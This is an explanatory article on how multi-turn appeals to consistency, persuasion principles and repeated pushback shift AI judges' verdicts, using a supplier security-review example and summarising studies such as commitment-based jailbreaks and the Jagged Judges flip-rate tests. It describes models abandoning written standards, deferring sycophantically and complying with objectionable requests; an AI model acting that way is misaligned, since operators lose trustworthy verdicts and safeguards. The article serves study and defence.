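# Multi-turn posture drift: how appeals to consistency can move an AI reviewer off its standards, and how the shift can be detected

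## What an AI reviewer is and how its standards can shift within a document

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges a document, an answer or a piece of code against a set of standards. Companies and researchers use such models to review code, moderate comments, grade exams and score the output of other models. Many papers call them AI judges or LLM (large language model) judges. The standards are the written criteria the reviewer must apply and the evidence each criterion requires. The reviewer's verdict is its decision or score on an item.

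An AI reviewer often gives many verdicts in one conversation. It may review a long document section by section, or the author may answer its objections and ask it to look again. Developers also run batches of unrelated items through a single conversation for efficiency, which led Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, to ask how earlier judgments affect later ones.

Posture drift is a shift, over several turns, in the standards a reviewer applies in practice, without new evidence to justify it. The written standards stay the same, but the reviewer changes how much proof it accepts as meeting them.

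### What the reviewer reads before each verdict

In the simplest arrangement, the reviewer receives the standards and the text, gives a verdict, and the exchange ends. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a strict version that makes a useful baseline. An automated agent inspects a computer system's configuration and writes a short report on the system's security weaknesses. A separate judge model then receives only an inventory of the system, the report, and four to ten yes/no checks. The report passes only if every answer is yes. Such a judge can misread a check or be too lenient, but concessions it made on an earlier report cannot affect its verdict on the current one.

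In a review over several turns, a turn is one message and the reply to it, and a section sent separately counts as a turn. Before each answer, the model rereads the history, which is everything earlier in the exchange, including its own replies. It has to do this because it keeps no memory of a conversation between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tells them to send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI gives developers much the same instructions. Both companies can also store the conversation so that the developer sends only what is new, but the model still works from the earlier text, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as input.

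Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, a paper about detecting attacks that unfold over several messages, write the history at turn $t$ as

$$H_t = \{(u_1, r_1), (u_2, r_2), \dots, u_t\}$$

where each $u$ is a message from the user and each $r$ a reply from the model. For a reviewer, $u_1$ holds the first section and $r_1$ the first verdict. By the time the sixth section arrives the model is reading eleven messages, five of which it wrote itself, and the sixth verdict can depend on those five just as it depends on the text under review. Nothing in the format marks an earlier verdict as provisional or mistaken.

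The history is still worth keeping. A reviewer that no longer has access to section 1 cannot detect that section 5 contradicts it, and may ask the author for a document it has already received.

### A supplier's security statement

Suppose a company wants to buy a software service and asks the supplier for a security statement in six sections. The company has an AI reviewer check one section per turn. The reviewer's standards require, for every section, a document from an outside auditor who tested the supplier's claim.

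| Section | What the standards demand | What the reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access to customer data | An outside auditor's test of who can open customer records | The auditor's report |
| 2. Staff training | An outside auditor's check of the attendance records | The supplier's own word that all staff attend |
| 3. Backups | An outside auditor's trial restoration of a backup | The supplier's summary of its own trial, with a reference to section 2 |
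| 4. Software updates | An outside auditor's inspection of a sample of machines | The supplier's own word, with a reference to sections 2 and 3 |
| 5. Response to break-ins | An outside auditor's report on a rehearsal | The supplier's own word, with a reference to the earlier sections |
| 6. Subcontractors | An independent audit report on each subcontractor | The supplier's own word about companies that it does not run |

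Staff training is a minor point, and many human reviewers would also have accepted the supplier's word on it. From section 3 onwards, the supplier makes an appeal to consistency, arguing that the reviewer should accept something now because of what it accepted or acknowledged earlier. The supplier is right that the reviewer accepted its word on training, and each step looks small compared with the one before. But the supplier has fallen short of the written standards in every section since the second, and the issues have become much more serious. The buyer ends up with six acceptances, only one of which is based on an audit.

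The idea comes from psychology. *Compliance without pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966) described the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Finding out how strongly a language model's earlier answers influence its later ones requires separate experiments on models.

Auditors have long had rules for the kind of evidence in the right-hand column. One source is *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It covers company accounts rather than software suppliers, so it applies here only by analogy, though a close one. Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside, and asking a company's own staff is never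 enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works. More evidence of the same type also cannot make up for poor quality. Under that last rule, the supplier's assurances in sections 2 to 5 do not support its assurance in section 6, however many of them the reviewer has accepted.

A supplier's own account has some value. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has one level in its certification scheme for self-assessment and another for third-party audits. A buyer could reasonably accept self-assessment when little is at risk. But the buyer in the example asked for audits, and the reviewer has no authority to relax that requirement.

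*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026) describes an existing tool for this kind of work. The tool goes through an organisation's security policies one control at a time (a control is a safeguard, such as a rule on passwords). For each control, it records a suggested assessment, the policy passages that support it and anything that was missing. A human expert then accepts, revises or rejects the suggestion. If the supplier's reviewer kept such a record, its entry for section 3 would cite an internal summary and an earlier verdict where it should cite an auditor's report. A person checking the entry could spot that much more easily than in a fluent paragraph of approval.

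*Unsupported-Belief Reinforcement as a Reproducible Failure Boundary in Multi-Turn Conversational Systems*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, describes a related failure outside document review. A conversational system can accumulate unsupported premises from turn to turn, and tests of single turns can understate the problem. The study was a small pilot of 27 conversations, each twelve turns long, with synthetic personas in place of real users. The acceptance in section 2 is also an unsupported premise, because nobody checked it and four later verdicts depend on it.

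### Related names for related things

"Posture drift" is not an established term. The word "posture" can mislead because security staff use "security posture" for the state of an organisation's defences, whereas here it describes the reviewer. Researchers use several related terms, which differ mainly in what is said to change.

Albrethsen and colleagues use "drift" to describe a change in the user. They define "intent drift" as a gradual shift from legitimate inquiry to adversarial steering, and they use "semantic drift" loosely for the way a series of harmless-looking messages builds up to a violation. The supplier's intent does not drift in this sense, because the supplier wants approval in both section 1 and section 6. A detector that looks for a change of purpose might well find nothing.

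Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measure semantic drift as the cosine distance between two vectors, one encoding the declared purpose of a session and the other a summary of the conversation at each later turn. The distance runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). The supplier's exchange would probably score low, since all six sections are about security. Intent drift is one of the paper's five types of threat. Another, "behavioral conditioning", is much closer to posture drift. In it, repeated reframing and pressure move a model from refusal towards compliance, though no single message looks abnormal. Mishra and colleagues track this with a "compliance gradient", the slope of the model's refusal rate over recent turns with its sign reversed, so that a falling refusal rate gives a positive value.

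Each section of a document makes a different claim, so a falling rejection rate might mean that the reviewer has become more lenient or that the later sections are better. This makes it hard to apply the compliance gradient to reviewers by counting rejections instead of refusals.

Other researchers study how faithfully a model follows its instructions. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses the term "context drift" and tests whether a model keeps to fixed constraints while conflicting instructions arrive over several turns. In one example, a small Llama model exceeded its word limit on the second and third turns and recovered on the fourth, after a reminder. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) deals with models that slip out of an assigned role. It cites Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the original instruction loses influence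 as the text around it grows.

Posture drift belongs in this family because a reviewer's standards are also instructions. It is harder to measure than a broken word limit, which anyone can check by counting, because a reviewer can still quote the audit requirement correctly in section 6 while accepting something that does not meet it.

### Noise, justified revision and hidden instructions

Not every odd verdict is a sign of drift. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same text. Temkit measured both this noise and the effect of history. The experiment put yes/no questions to eleven models: whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, whether a meal was healthy. With no history, ten repetitions of the same question agreed 97.1% of the time on average. Temkit then placed the same items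 after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. In some of these histories 90% of the answers were "no", in others 90% were "yes", and the rest were evenly split. The bias score for an item is a difference of two probabilities,

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{no history})$$

where $r^*$ is the answer under study, for instance "no" after a history of mostly "no". Each probability is the share of the ten repetitions that gave that answer.

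Nine of the eleven models shifted by a statistically significant amount, though one of the nine, Qwen3 4B, shifted in the opposite direction from its history. The average shift was about five percentage points towards "no". (In the paper's formula, a positive score means that the model followed its history, but in the results section a negative score means this.) Histories full of rejections had 1.62 times the effect of histories full of approvals, and five turns had as much effect as fifty.

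This evidence shows that a model's past verdicts can move its later ones even when no user offers an opinion, and that a six-section document is long enough for this to happen. The flat curve also fits poorly with the idea that standards fade gradually as a conversation grows, at least for short yes/no judgments. But the net movement was towards strictness, and approvals influenced later verdicts less than rejections did, so on these numbers, accumulated verdicts do not explain a slide into leniency like the one in the table. The supplier example also has an author who points to the earlier acceptance and argues from it, which Temkit deliberately left out.

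Noise and drift are also hard to tell apart on borderline items, where drift tends to be larger. With a history present, a model shifted about twice as much on items where it had wavered without one as on items where it had been certain. Rerunning a borderline section once therefore reveals very little about whether a change is noise or drift. A reliable check compares several runs with the history to several without it.

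A good reviewer changes its mind when the evidence warrants it. If the supplier sends an auditor's report on staff training after section 4, the reviewer should reconsider section 2, and if that report contradicts the attendance figures, it should check the rest of the document more closely. The PCAOB likewise requires human auditors who find conflicting evidence from two sources to do the work needed to resolve the matter and consider what it means for other parts of the audit. A change from the first verdict is called a flip. It is corrective if it moves towards the correct label and corrupting if it moves away from it.

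Checking what changed between the two verdicts separates drift from revision. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) kept the material under judgment identical and varied only the conversation after the decision, and the judges' verdicts still changed. Those changes could not have been responses to new material.

"New evidence" has to include evidence that the reviewer is considering for the first time. For example, if the supplier points to an audit certificate in an appendix that the reviewer overlooked, the reviewer should change its verdict even though the document has not changed. The supplier's reminder about section 2 still does not qualify, because it contains no information about backups.

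When standards are vague and a reviewer has to settle on an interpretation early in a document, it would be unfair to tighten that interpretation halfway through, because like cases deserve like treatment. Here the standards are explicit, and the acceptance in section 2 was an error. The supplier has no reason to propose reopening section 2, but the reviewer can restore consistency by doing so.

Hidden instructions are a different problem. Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues, in *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, describe scientific preprints found to contain invisible text meant to persuade an AI reviewer to write a positive review. Such an instruction sits in one place, so finding and deleting it solves the problem. The supplier gives no orders, and its references to section 2 are visible, polite and true. Deleting any one of them would leave the others in place.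 The two problems can overlap. Mishra and colleagues use "context poisoning" to mean misleading, policy-like instructions that a user plants in the history and that the model relies on in later turns.

### Who controls what

The author (here, the supplier) writes the text and answers the reviewer's questions. The operator (here, the buyer who runs the reviewer) controls the standards and the history. The history includes the author's words, but the operator decides whether the model reads them again.

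That power extends to the model's own earlier messages, which Anthropic lets developers write themselves. On its recent models, developers can also insert a new system instruction partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the one at the start. The buyer could restate the audit requirement before section 3, remove the verdict on section 2, or begin each section with an empty history. Few of these happen by default. Mishra and colleagues observe that systems typically treat earlier messages as trusted context even when a user controls them.

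The operator also chooses where to put a check. A single-message scanner scores each message separately, so it is poorly suited to detecting a pattern made of harmless references. A conversation-level check takes the whole exchange as its input. With state tracking, the operator keeps a compact record, updates it every turn and tests it against a rule or threshold. For the supplier, a running count of sections accepted without an audit might be enough. History-free review gives the same material to a model that has not seen the earlier exchange. Temkit recommends a similar method, using a fresh context for each item, as the simplest fix. This loses little except efficiency when the items are unrelated. It loses more when they are sections of one document, because a reviewer given only section 6 cannot check whether the auditor's report in section 1 also covered the subcontractors' staff.

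## Two experiments on whether a model's earlier answers bind it

The supplier's references to section 2 can help its case only if the reviewer's earlier acceptance influences its later judgment. People are often influenced by their earlier positions, partly because others remember what they said and can hold it against them, but a language model has no reputation to protect. Temkit found that earlier verdicts had a small effect, mostly towards strictness, but nobody in those conversations used them as an argument. Two other experiments are closer to the supplier's case. In one, models received a harder request after granting an easy one. In the other, models answered a question twice, sometimes with their first answer in view and sometimes without it.

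### An easy request before a harder one

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, *PNAS*, May 2026) tested seven principles of persuasion on language models. Psychologists have long studied these principles in people, and Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper, had set them out in his book *Influence*. The relevant principle here is commitment. People who have taken a position try to act consistently with it, which makes them more likely to grant related requests, as in the foot-in-the-door effect.

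The team used three reasoning models, which deliberate in text before they answer: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every conversation ended with a request for instructions to make a regulated substance, which the models should refuse. The researchers first tested all the candidate requests without persuasion, then drew six from those that models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with. The results therefore describe borderline requests, and the effect could be smaller for requests that models firmly refuse.

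For each principle, the team wrote one message that used it and a control message of similar length, tone and context. With 500 conversations for every combination of model, request, principle and version, the total came to

$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000$$

Another language model graded each reply as no, partial or full compliance. Two human raters also graded a sample, and their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73. The sample contained 70 conversations, according to *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost. That is a small check for such a large study, but probably good enough for comparing averages over thousands of replies.

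Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% overall. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. In the commitment arm's 18,000 conversations, compliance rose from 47% to 83%. That 36-point gain is about a third of the total effect, and the other six principles gained about 12 points on average. Dolan describes the overall rates as compliance "in some capacity", so the 83% probably includes partial answers.

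In a pilot from the previous year, *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that does not reason before it answers. They graded replies only as yes or no. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. Commitment raised it from 18.8% to 100% for a mild request (to insult the user) and from 0.7% to 100% for a serious one. With the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only half of the cases. In the rest, compliance was already near its maximum or stayed near zero. The later study used different models, harder requests and a finer scale, so the drop in persuasion's effect from about 40 points to 16 does not measure how much models have improved.

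Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the message. Compliance with the control messages also varied with wording, from 19% to 57% across the seven arms, although every arm used the same models and the same six requests. The neutral text around a request thus made a difference of 38 points, slightly more than commitment did. In the pilot, control compliance with the serious request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%.

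### What the earlier turn adds

In the commitment arm, the control was the target request alone. In the other version, the model had already granted in full an easier request on a related subject. That conversation contains a commitment, if a model can make one, but it also contains a precedent and a topic. The precedent is a complete answer to a similar question, in the format and at the level of detail that the target request calls for. Language models are good at continuing patterns in their input, and they might continue this one even if they had not written the first answer. The easier request may also make the harder one look like part of an ordinary course of study.

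The other arms help a little to separate these explanations. In the reciprocity arm, where the user offers the model a favour before asking for one, both versions of the message contained related material from the user. Compliance with the control version was 24%, about half the rate for the bare request. Related material alone is apparently not enough to raise compliance, which makes an effect of the model's own earlier answer somewhat more plausible. But neutral changes in wording affected compliance so much in this study that a comparison across arms is weak evidence.

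The pilot gives mixed evidence on whether any earlier turn would have the same effect. Meincke and colleagues also used two-turn conversations in the scarcity arm, which tested the pressure of limited time. In that arm's control version, the model complied with the mild request 13% of the time, compared with 19% when nothing came before the request. It complied with the serious request 48% of the time, compared with 0.7% when nothing came before it.

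The study did not include a cleaner test, which would keep the earlier exchange word for word and change only who had supposedly written the answer. If compliance stayed near 83%, the precedent would be responsible, but if it fell towards 47%, the cause would be the model's link to its own answer. The result would matter to operators because relabelling an old verdict could weaken a pull towards consistency but would leave a precedent in place. Removing the verdict from the history would address both influences.

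The user in the commitment arm didn't appeal to the earlier answer, either. They just made the next request, whereas the supplier openly cites section 2. An open appeal could work better, because it gives the reviewer a reason, or worse, because the reviewer may recognise it as a tactic. Meincke and colleagues found that the models, in their written reasoning, sometimes identified a persuasion attempt. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates "plummet" when this happens.

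The task also differed. A model that refuses a request is deciding whether to act, while a reviewer compares a text with a criterion. The supplier's reviewer can point to a missing auditor's report, and that definite requirement may be easier to maintain than a general policy of caution. But the reviewer may be more vulnerable in another respect, because accepting section 2 was already a mistake, whereas granting the easy request may have been proper. The experiment shows an acceptable answer making an unacceptable one more likely, but it does not show one error leading to the next.

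### The first answer in view or out of it

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used a method that relies on deleting a model's answer from the history. This method would not work on people, because they cannot forget an answer on demand.

The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave a model a question with two possible answers, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a certain city. They recorded its choice and the probability it assigned to that choice. Then they asked the question again, adding advice that supposedly came from a second model. The conversation history included the first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the researchers replaced it with "xx". The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and it came with one of six stated accuracies,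 from 50% (chance) to 100%. The second model did not exist, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy. This made 36 conditions, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions in each.

Gemma changed its initial answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed roughly one in eight hidden ones, judging from the published averages. Those changes reflect random variation and small differences in the prompt, so seeing the answer prevented even changes unrelated to advice. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the model had learned nothing new about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option for having chosen it.

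The pull was also present in three other models. They differed widely, however, in how well a visible answer stood up to opposing advice:

| Model | Changed a visible answer | Changed a hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% |

GPT-4o is the exception. It had the bias too, changing only 0.7% of its visible answers when the advice was blank, against 35.2% of its hidden ones, but opposing advice almost cancelled the bias. A fifth model, a small one from DeepSeek, could not follow the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the advice agreed with it. All four models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

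Kumaran and colleagues tested two simpler explanations, one of which was that the model merely copies the answer it sees. They asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model could answer almost perfectly, and showed it the wrong answer as if it were its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was really its own, so it was still using the question. It still kept the obviously wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, averaged over all kinds of advice.

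The other possibility was that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge the model has to recall from its training. To test this, the team invented cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed fewer of its answers when they were visible (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%). This version is the closest to document review, because a reviewer also has the relevant text in front of it.

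### How much weight criticism gets

The same experiment shows how strongly advice moved the model, and whether it should have. Suppose the model gives its first answer a probability $p$ of being right, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the new probability should be

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $a$ is 0.7, the result is 0.63, so an ideal reasoner would lose some confidence but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's loss of confidence averaged 2.58 times the ideal loss. In this example, a loss that large would lower the probability to about 0.37, and the model would switch to the other answer. This is only an illustration, because the factor is an average over many trials. Gemma gave agreeing advice almost the correct weight, at 1.1 times the ideal. When the first answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice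 the weight it should have, after a correction for the extra confidence that comes from seeing the answer.

When Gemma could not see its earlier answer and its confidence was below about 0.77, it followed advice that was no better than a coin toss more than half the time. Advice that unreliable should not have affected its answer.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, a tendency known as sycophancy. But they argue that sycophancy alone does not explain their results, because a purely sycophantic model would also give too much weight to agreement, and seeing its earlier answer would not make it defend that answer. They instead propose two separate tendencies, in which the model sticks to its own visible answer and overreacts to disagreement. The model received advice only once in each trial, so these figures do not show how it responds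 to sustained pressure.

### Whose answer it was

In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that another model of similar size had given the first answer. Seeing that answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed visible answers 33.2% of the time and hidden ones 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that Gemma had been sticking to its own answers, not to just any earlier answer it could see.

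However, the message also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and the original experiment included no such remark about Gemma's own first answer. Since both the answer's source and the remark about accuracy changed, some of the drop in influence may come from ordinary doubt about an unknown source. The result also does not mean that verdicts from other judges never influence a reviewer.

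More recent evidence supports this. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented a position the model had not chosen as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. Models were more influenced by views presented as their own earlier judgments. An author might therefore be able to influence an AI reviewer by citing a concession it never made. An operator who keeps a record of the reviewer's verdicts can check such claims. Moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether this influence made the models' judgments worse.

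*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which studies a task closer to reviewing, found across ten models that a model tends to rate the same output more favourably when it appears in the model's own earlier turn than when a user presents it. A label naming the model as the author has little effect by itself. Gemma did respond to a label, but that label denied authorship, and the answer seems to have stayed in Gemma's own turn, since the published changes to the prompt concern only the message after it. A model may treat whatever appears in its own turns as its own unless the prompt says otherwise. That would also make the commitment arm easier to explain as consistency, because the earlier answer there was in the model's own turn, but it would not rule out precedent.

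Developers may be able to train some of this bias away. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, studied a version in which a model attributes more good features to the option it chose than to the one it rejected. They fine-tuned four models on 2,500 question-and-answer pairs, some of which assessed the same feature twice, once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The bias fell by more than 80% on a test of what the models recalled about the options and by more than 94% on a test of how the models scored them.

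Changing the prompt was less reliable. When Zhuang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, the measured gap in good features fell from 0.32 to 0.16 for GPT-4o mini but rose from 0.07 to 0.28 for a large Qwen model. Operators should therefore test such an instruction on the model they use.

### Strict first verdicts and lax ones

Neither the commitment experiment nor the change-of-mind experiment involved a reviewer with written standards, so applying their combined results to document review requires inference.

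Suppose the reviewer rejects section 3 because no auditor tested the backups, and the supplier objects without sending a report. If the reviewer behaves like Gemma, seeing its earlier rejection should help it stand firm, since Gemma abandoned 39% of its answers under opposing advice when it could see them and 85% when they were hidden. An operator who clears the history but passes on the objection would remove that protection. Seeing its earlier answers gave GPT-4o hardly any protection.

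The same pull would also preserve the lax acceptance of section 2. When given nothing new, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. But this doesn't explain why the reviewer would also be lenient on section 3, which requires the earlier answer to affect a different question. The evidence for that effect comes from the commitment arm, where compliance with a new request rose 36 points after an earlier answer. Some or all of that rise may come from precedent.

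The size of each step may matter too. In another part of their study, Wang and Koch gave models arguments for positions at various distances from their own. The models moved 30 to 50% of the way towards a view one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. An author who asks for slightly more each time would stay within the range where models move most. The pattern did not hold for factual questions, though, and whether an auditor's report exists is one. It is more likely to apply to standards that leave room for judgment, such as whether a test was thorough enough.

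The supplier also has reason to object to a rejection but not to an acceptance. A model that overreacts to criticism would err in both directions if it had critics on both sides, but here the only critic wants looser verdicts. In the experiment, GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its visible answers when the advice was blank and 83.8% when the advice opposed them. A reviewer that behaved this way would almost never reopen a concession and would abandon most of the rejections that the supplier contested. Because the supplier has an obvious interest in the outcome, its objections might carry less weight than the experiment's advice, which had a stated accuracy of 75% on average.

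The timing of the appeal should matter as well. If the supplier cites section 2 when it first submits section 3, the reviewer has not yet judged the backups, and its most recent verdict is the concession on section 2. If the reviewer has already rejected section 3, that rejection works against the influence of its earlier acceptance. It would therefore make sense to have the reviewer judge the evidence for a section before it reads any argument from precedent, although neither experiment tested that order.

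An operator could also present all earlier verdicts as another reviewer's. When this was done with Gemma, seeing an earlier answer no longer influenced it, so a reviewer would lose its inclination to stand by its strict verdicts as well as its lax ones. Keeping only the rejections in view would avoid this, but Temkit found that histories full of rejections had the stronger effect on later answers, and a reviewer with such a history might begin to reject sections that meet the standards.

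## Nine AI judges under ten turns of pressure

*Jagged Judges*, which Meta published in August 2026, had nine models judge texts against written criteria and then face objections to each verdict for up to ten turns. The situation of the supplier's reviewer is closer to this test than to the change-of-mind experiment, in which models answered quiz questions, received one piece of advice and had no written standards to apply.

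### The judges and the challenges

The judges were GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI; Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 Opus from Anthropic; Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google; and two versions of xAI's Grok-4.1, one of which reasons before it answers. They assessed material from six datasets. For WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF, they judged whether a chatbot's reply was safe. For ToxiGen, they judged whether a statement about a group of people was toxic, and for MAGE, whether a person or a machine wrote a text. For Paired Prompts, they rated replies to political questions once for hedging and once for refusal to answer.

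The team tested each of the seven criteria on a two-way scale, such as safe or unsafe, and again on a scale from 1 to 5, making 14 judging tasks with about 100 items each. Every trial began with the judge's verdict before any pressure, which the team labels L0. A challenger then disputed that verdict in one of six ways.

| Level | What the challenger does |
|---|---|
| L1 | Expresses mild doubt and asks the judge to reconsider |
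| L2 | Argues for the opposite verdict |
| L3 | Attributes such an argument to an experienced expert |
| L4 | Claims that three independent reviewers all reached the opposite verdict |
| L5 | Cycles through L1 to L4 in random order |
| L6 | Reads the whole exchange and writes each new challenge to fit it |

Other models wrote the arguments of the fictional expert and three fictional reviewers in advance. At L1 to L4, the judge received the same kind of challenge at every turn. At L6, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and Grok-4.1 Reasoning) each tried to change the verdict on every item. These persuaders could read the criteria, the item and the exchange, while the judge saw only what looked like an ordinary user's replies. GPT-5 also served as an observer, reading each reply and recording the judge's current verdict. A person checked the recorded verdicts for 100 transcripts, and the team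 reports high agreement but gives no figure.

### What counts as a flip

On the two-way scale, any change from the L0 verdict is a flip (called a "wiggle" in the paper). On the five-point scale, the score must move at least two places, such as from 4 to 2. A score that starts at 3 must therefore reach 1 or 5. The team describes the rule as equivalent to crossing the midpoint for all other starting scores, although a drop from 5 to 3 meets the rule without crossing it.

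For $N$ items and a pressure level $\ell$, the flip rate is

$$w_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[V_\ell(i) \neq V_{L0}(i)\right]$$

where $V_\ell(i)$ is the verdict on item $i$ after the challenge, and the bracket counts 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The retention rate is the remainder, $1 - w_\ell$. Neither number depends on whether the verdict was right, so a judge that never flips may simply be wrong every time.

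To measure how much verdicts move without any pressure, the team ran three tests that gave the judge no reason to change its verdict. They repeated the identical request ten times, added a random 64-character string that the judge was told to ignore, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average across these tests, each judge changed its verdict 2–9% of the time.

This background rate is a poor guide to how a judge handles objections. Claude Opus had the lowest rate, at 2%, but it changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure and was the fourth easiest to persuade. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher background rate than Opus, but it flipped only 7% of the time on the first scripted challenge, barely above that rate. An operator who gets the same verdict from several reruns has therefore learned little about how the reviewer will respond when the author objects.

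### How many verdicts moved

The paper's summary reports flip rates of 25–71% under scripted pushback and 62–91% against the adaptive persuader, and describes both as ranges across models. The published figures instead match ranges across tasks, averaged over all nine judges. Under the false consensus of L4, flip rates on the two-way tasks ranged from 25% on ToxiGen to 71% on MAGE, and the rate on five-point ToxiGen was 19%. Under L6, flip rates across the 14 tasks ranged from 62% to 91%.

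Individual judges differed more than this suggests. Over all tasks and levels, Grok-4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, while GPT-5 kept 42%. The top three were also the only judges run with reasoning on. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, Grok-4.1 without reasoning kept 65%. Reasoning may well help, but the two Gemini models came from a single provider, and nobody tested the remaining six judges with reasoning on.

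The same judge could also be firm on one task and weak on another. Claude Sonnet kept 83% of its verdicts on the five-point HH-RLHF task and 13% on the two-way hedging task. For seven of the nine models, though, the levels that worked best on one dataset were mostly those that worked best on another (the median correlation was at least 0.84). A test on borrowed material can thus suggest which kinds of objection a reviewer is weak against, but operators need to test it on their own documents to learn how often it will change its verdict.

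The following table shows how the average flip rates grew between the first challenge and the tenth.

| Level | Two-way, turn 1 | Two-way, turn 10 | Five-point, turn 1 | Five-point, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| L2 | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| L3 | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| L4 | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| L5 | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
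| L6 | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

Under the mild challenges of L1, L2 and L3, retention settled near 80% and barely changed after turn 2, so repeating the same challenge more than twice had little further effect. The false consensus of L4 had the largest effect in the first turn, lowering retention to about 73%, and levelled off around turn 4. The adaptive persuader was no more effective than the mild challenges at first, but retention kept falling with every turn until the judges had kept only about half of their verdicts.

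Oddly, L1 overtook L2. A single argument (L2) moved more verdicts than a single expression of doubt (L1), but after ten turns doubt had moved slightly more on both scales, even though it gave the judge no argument to consider. The repeated questioning itself may explain some of this. The study has no arm in which the judge restates its verdict ten times to a user who expresses no doubt, so the size of this effect is unknown.

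The 50% is one persuader's success rate, while for the 62–91% range the team counted an item as flipped if any of the three persuaders succeeded. An author with only one attempt would therefore succeed at a rate closer to 50%, and one who can start again with a different line of argument would come closer to the 62–91% range.

It also mattered which model did the persuading. Claude Opus persuaded itself to change its verdict 70% of the time, and models from other companies 47% of the time. GPT-5.4 showed only a small difference, and Grok-4.1 Reasoning was worst at persuading itself, at 19%. A supplier that drafts its replies with the same model the buyer uses for reviewing could gain an advantage, at least with some models.

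### Sudden flips and sliding scores

The five-point results under L6 are the study's closest match to posture drift. Their flip rate rose from 10.2% at turn 1 to 44.5% at turn 10. According to the team, two-way flips tend to happen on turn 1 or never, while five-point flips are gradual movements that accumulate.

That description of the two-way scale fits L2 and L3 well, where the turn-1 rate was already about four-fifths of the turn-10 rate. It doesn't fit the adaptive persuader, where the two-way rate kept rising, from 30.5% to 54.5%. A pass/fail reviewer that withstands the first objection is safer than it was, but a persistent and attentive author can still persuade it in later turns.

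According to the team, the difference arises because a score can pass through intermediate values, whereas a two-way verdict has to change all at once. This is plausible, and the counting rule adds to the effect. A score that goes from 4 to 3 at turn 2 and from 3 to 2 at turn 6 counts as a flip only at turn 6. However, the averages cannot show whether individual scores changed gradually. A score that stayed at 4 for five turns and then fell straight to 2 would look the same in the table.

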